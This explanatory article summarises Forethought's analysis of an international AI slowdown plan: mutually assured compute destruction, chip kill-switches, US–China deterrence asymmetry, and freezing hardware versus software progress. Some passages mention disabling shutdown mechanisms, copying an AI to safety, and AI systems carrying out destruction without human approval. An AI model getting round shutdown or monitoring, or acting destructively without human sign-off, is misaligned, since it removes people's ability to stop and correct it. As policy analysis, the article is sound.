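Plan A's main safeguard is a threat to destroy the hardware of any country that breaks the agreement, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada, within American reach. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed threatening to sabotage any country's AI projects to deter it from seizing dominance in the field.

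Forethought doubts that countries could carry out the threat fast enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a breach, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheating country might have copied its AI to a safe place. The country could also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, and might send troops to defend its data centres. Having three or more leading countries would complicate matters further. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, neither China nor America could stop Europe alone.

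Forethought is most concerned that governments would not want to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a breach, since the other country would destroy its data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

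China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%. Each would keep some chips in secure storage, out of reach of the destruction, but the United States would own 80% of the stored chips and China 8%. Destroying everything else would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States would therefore have a stronger reason to act if China cheated, so the threat would probably deter China more than it would deter the United States.

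Forethought suggests a few remedies. Countries could keep their armed forces away from their own data centres, and AI systems everywhere could refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Highly reliable AI systems could also carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's economy.

### Holding hardware fixed

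Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. Fewer chips would accumulate, so a breakdown would be less explosive and governments could pause again more easily. But developers would have to get more out of smaller models, possibly by using neuralese, before they knew how to make such systems safe. Forethought replies that somebody will have to solve that problem eventually.

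Software is also harder to contain than hardware, because researchers can take ideas with them when they leave a laboratory. Forethought would limit the damage with better security and by favouring methods that work well only with a lot of compute, or only on the chips of approved projects. The success of scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer suggests that this is possible. But a method that needs a lot of compute at first may need much less a few years later.

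Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed along similar lines. One wanted to restrict the supply of compute heavily rather than try to stop algorithmic progress, and thought the restrictions alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another worried more about a new algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on what researchers could publish, whereas Plan A requires publication. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if governments had the will and could reduce the harm. The author also said that Plan S, a longer and stricter slowdown included as an option in the scenario, might be better than Plan A.

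Forethought's main reason for starting with software is that it keeps more options open. If software turned out to be too dangerous, governments could allow more chips, though factories would take years to build. If governments had started with hardware and found that they could not monitor it, they would have to persuade owners to scrap extremely valuable equipment. But starting with software is less reversible than it sounds, because nobody can withdraw an efficient algorithm once enough people know it, whereas governments can switch off or dismantle chips, however reluctantly.
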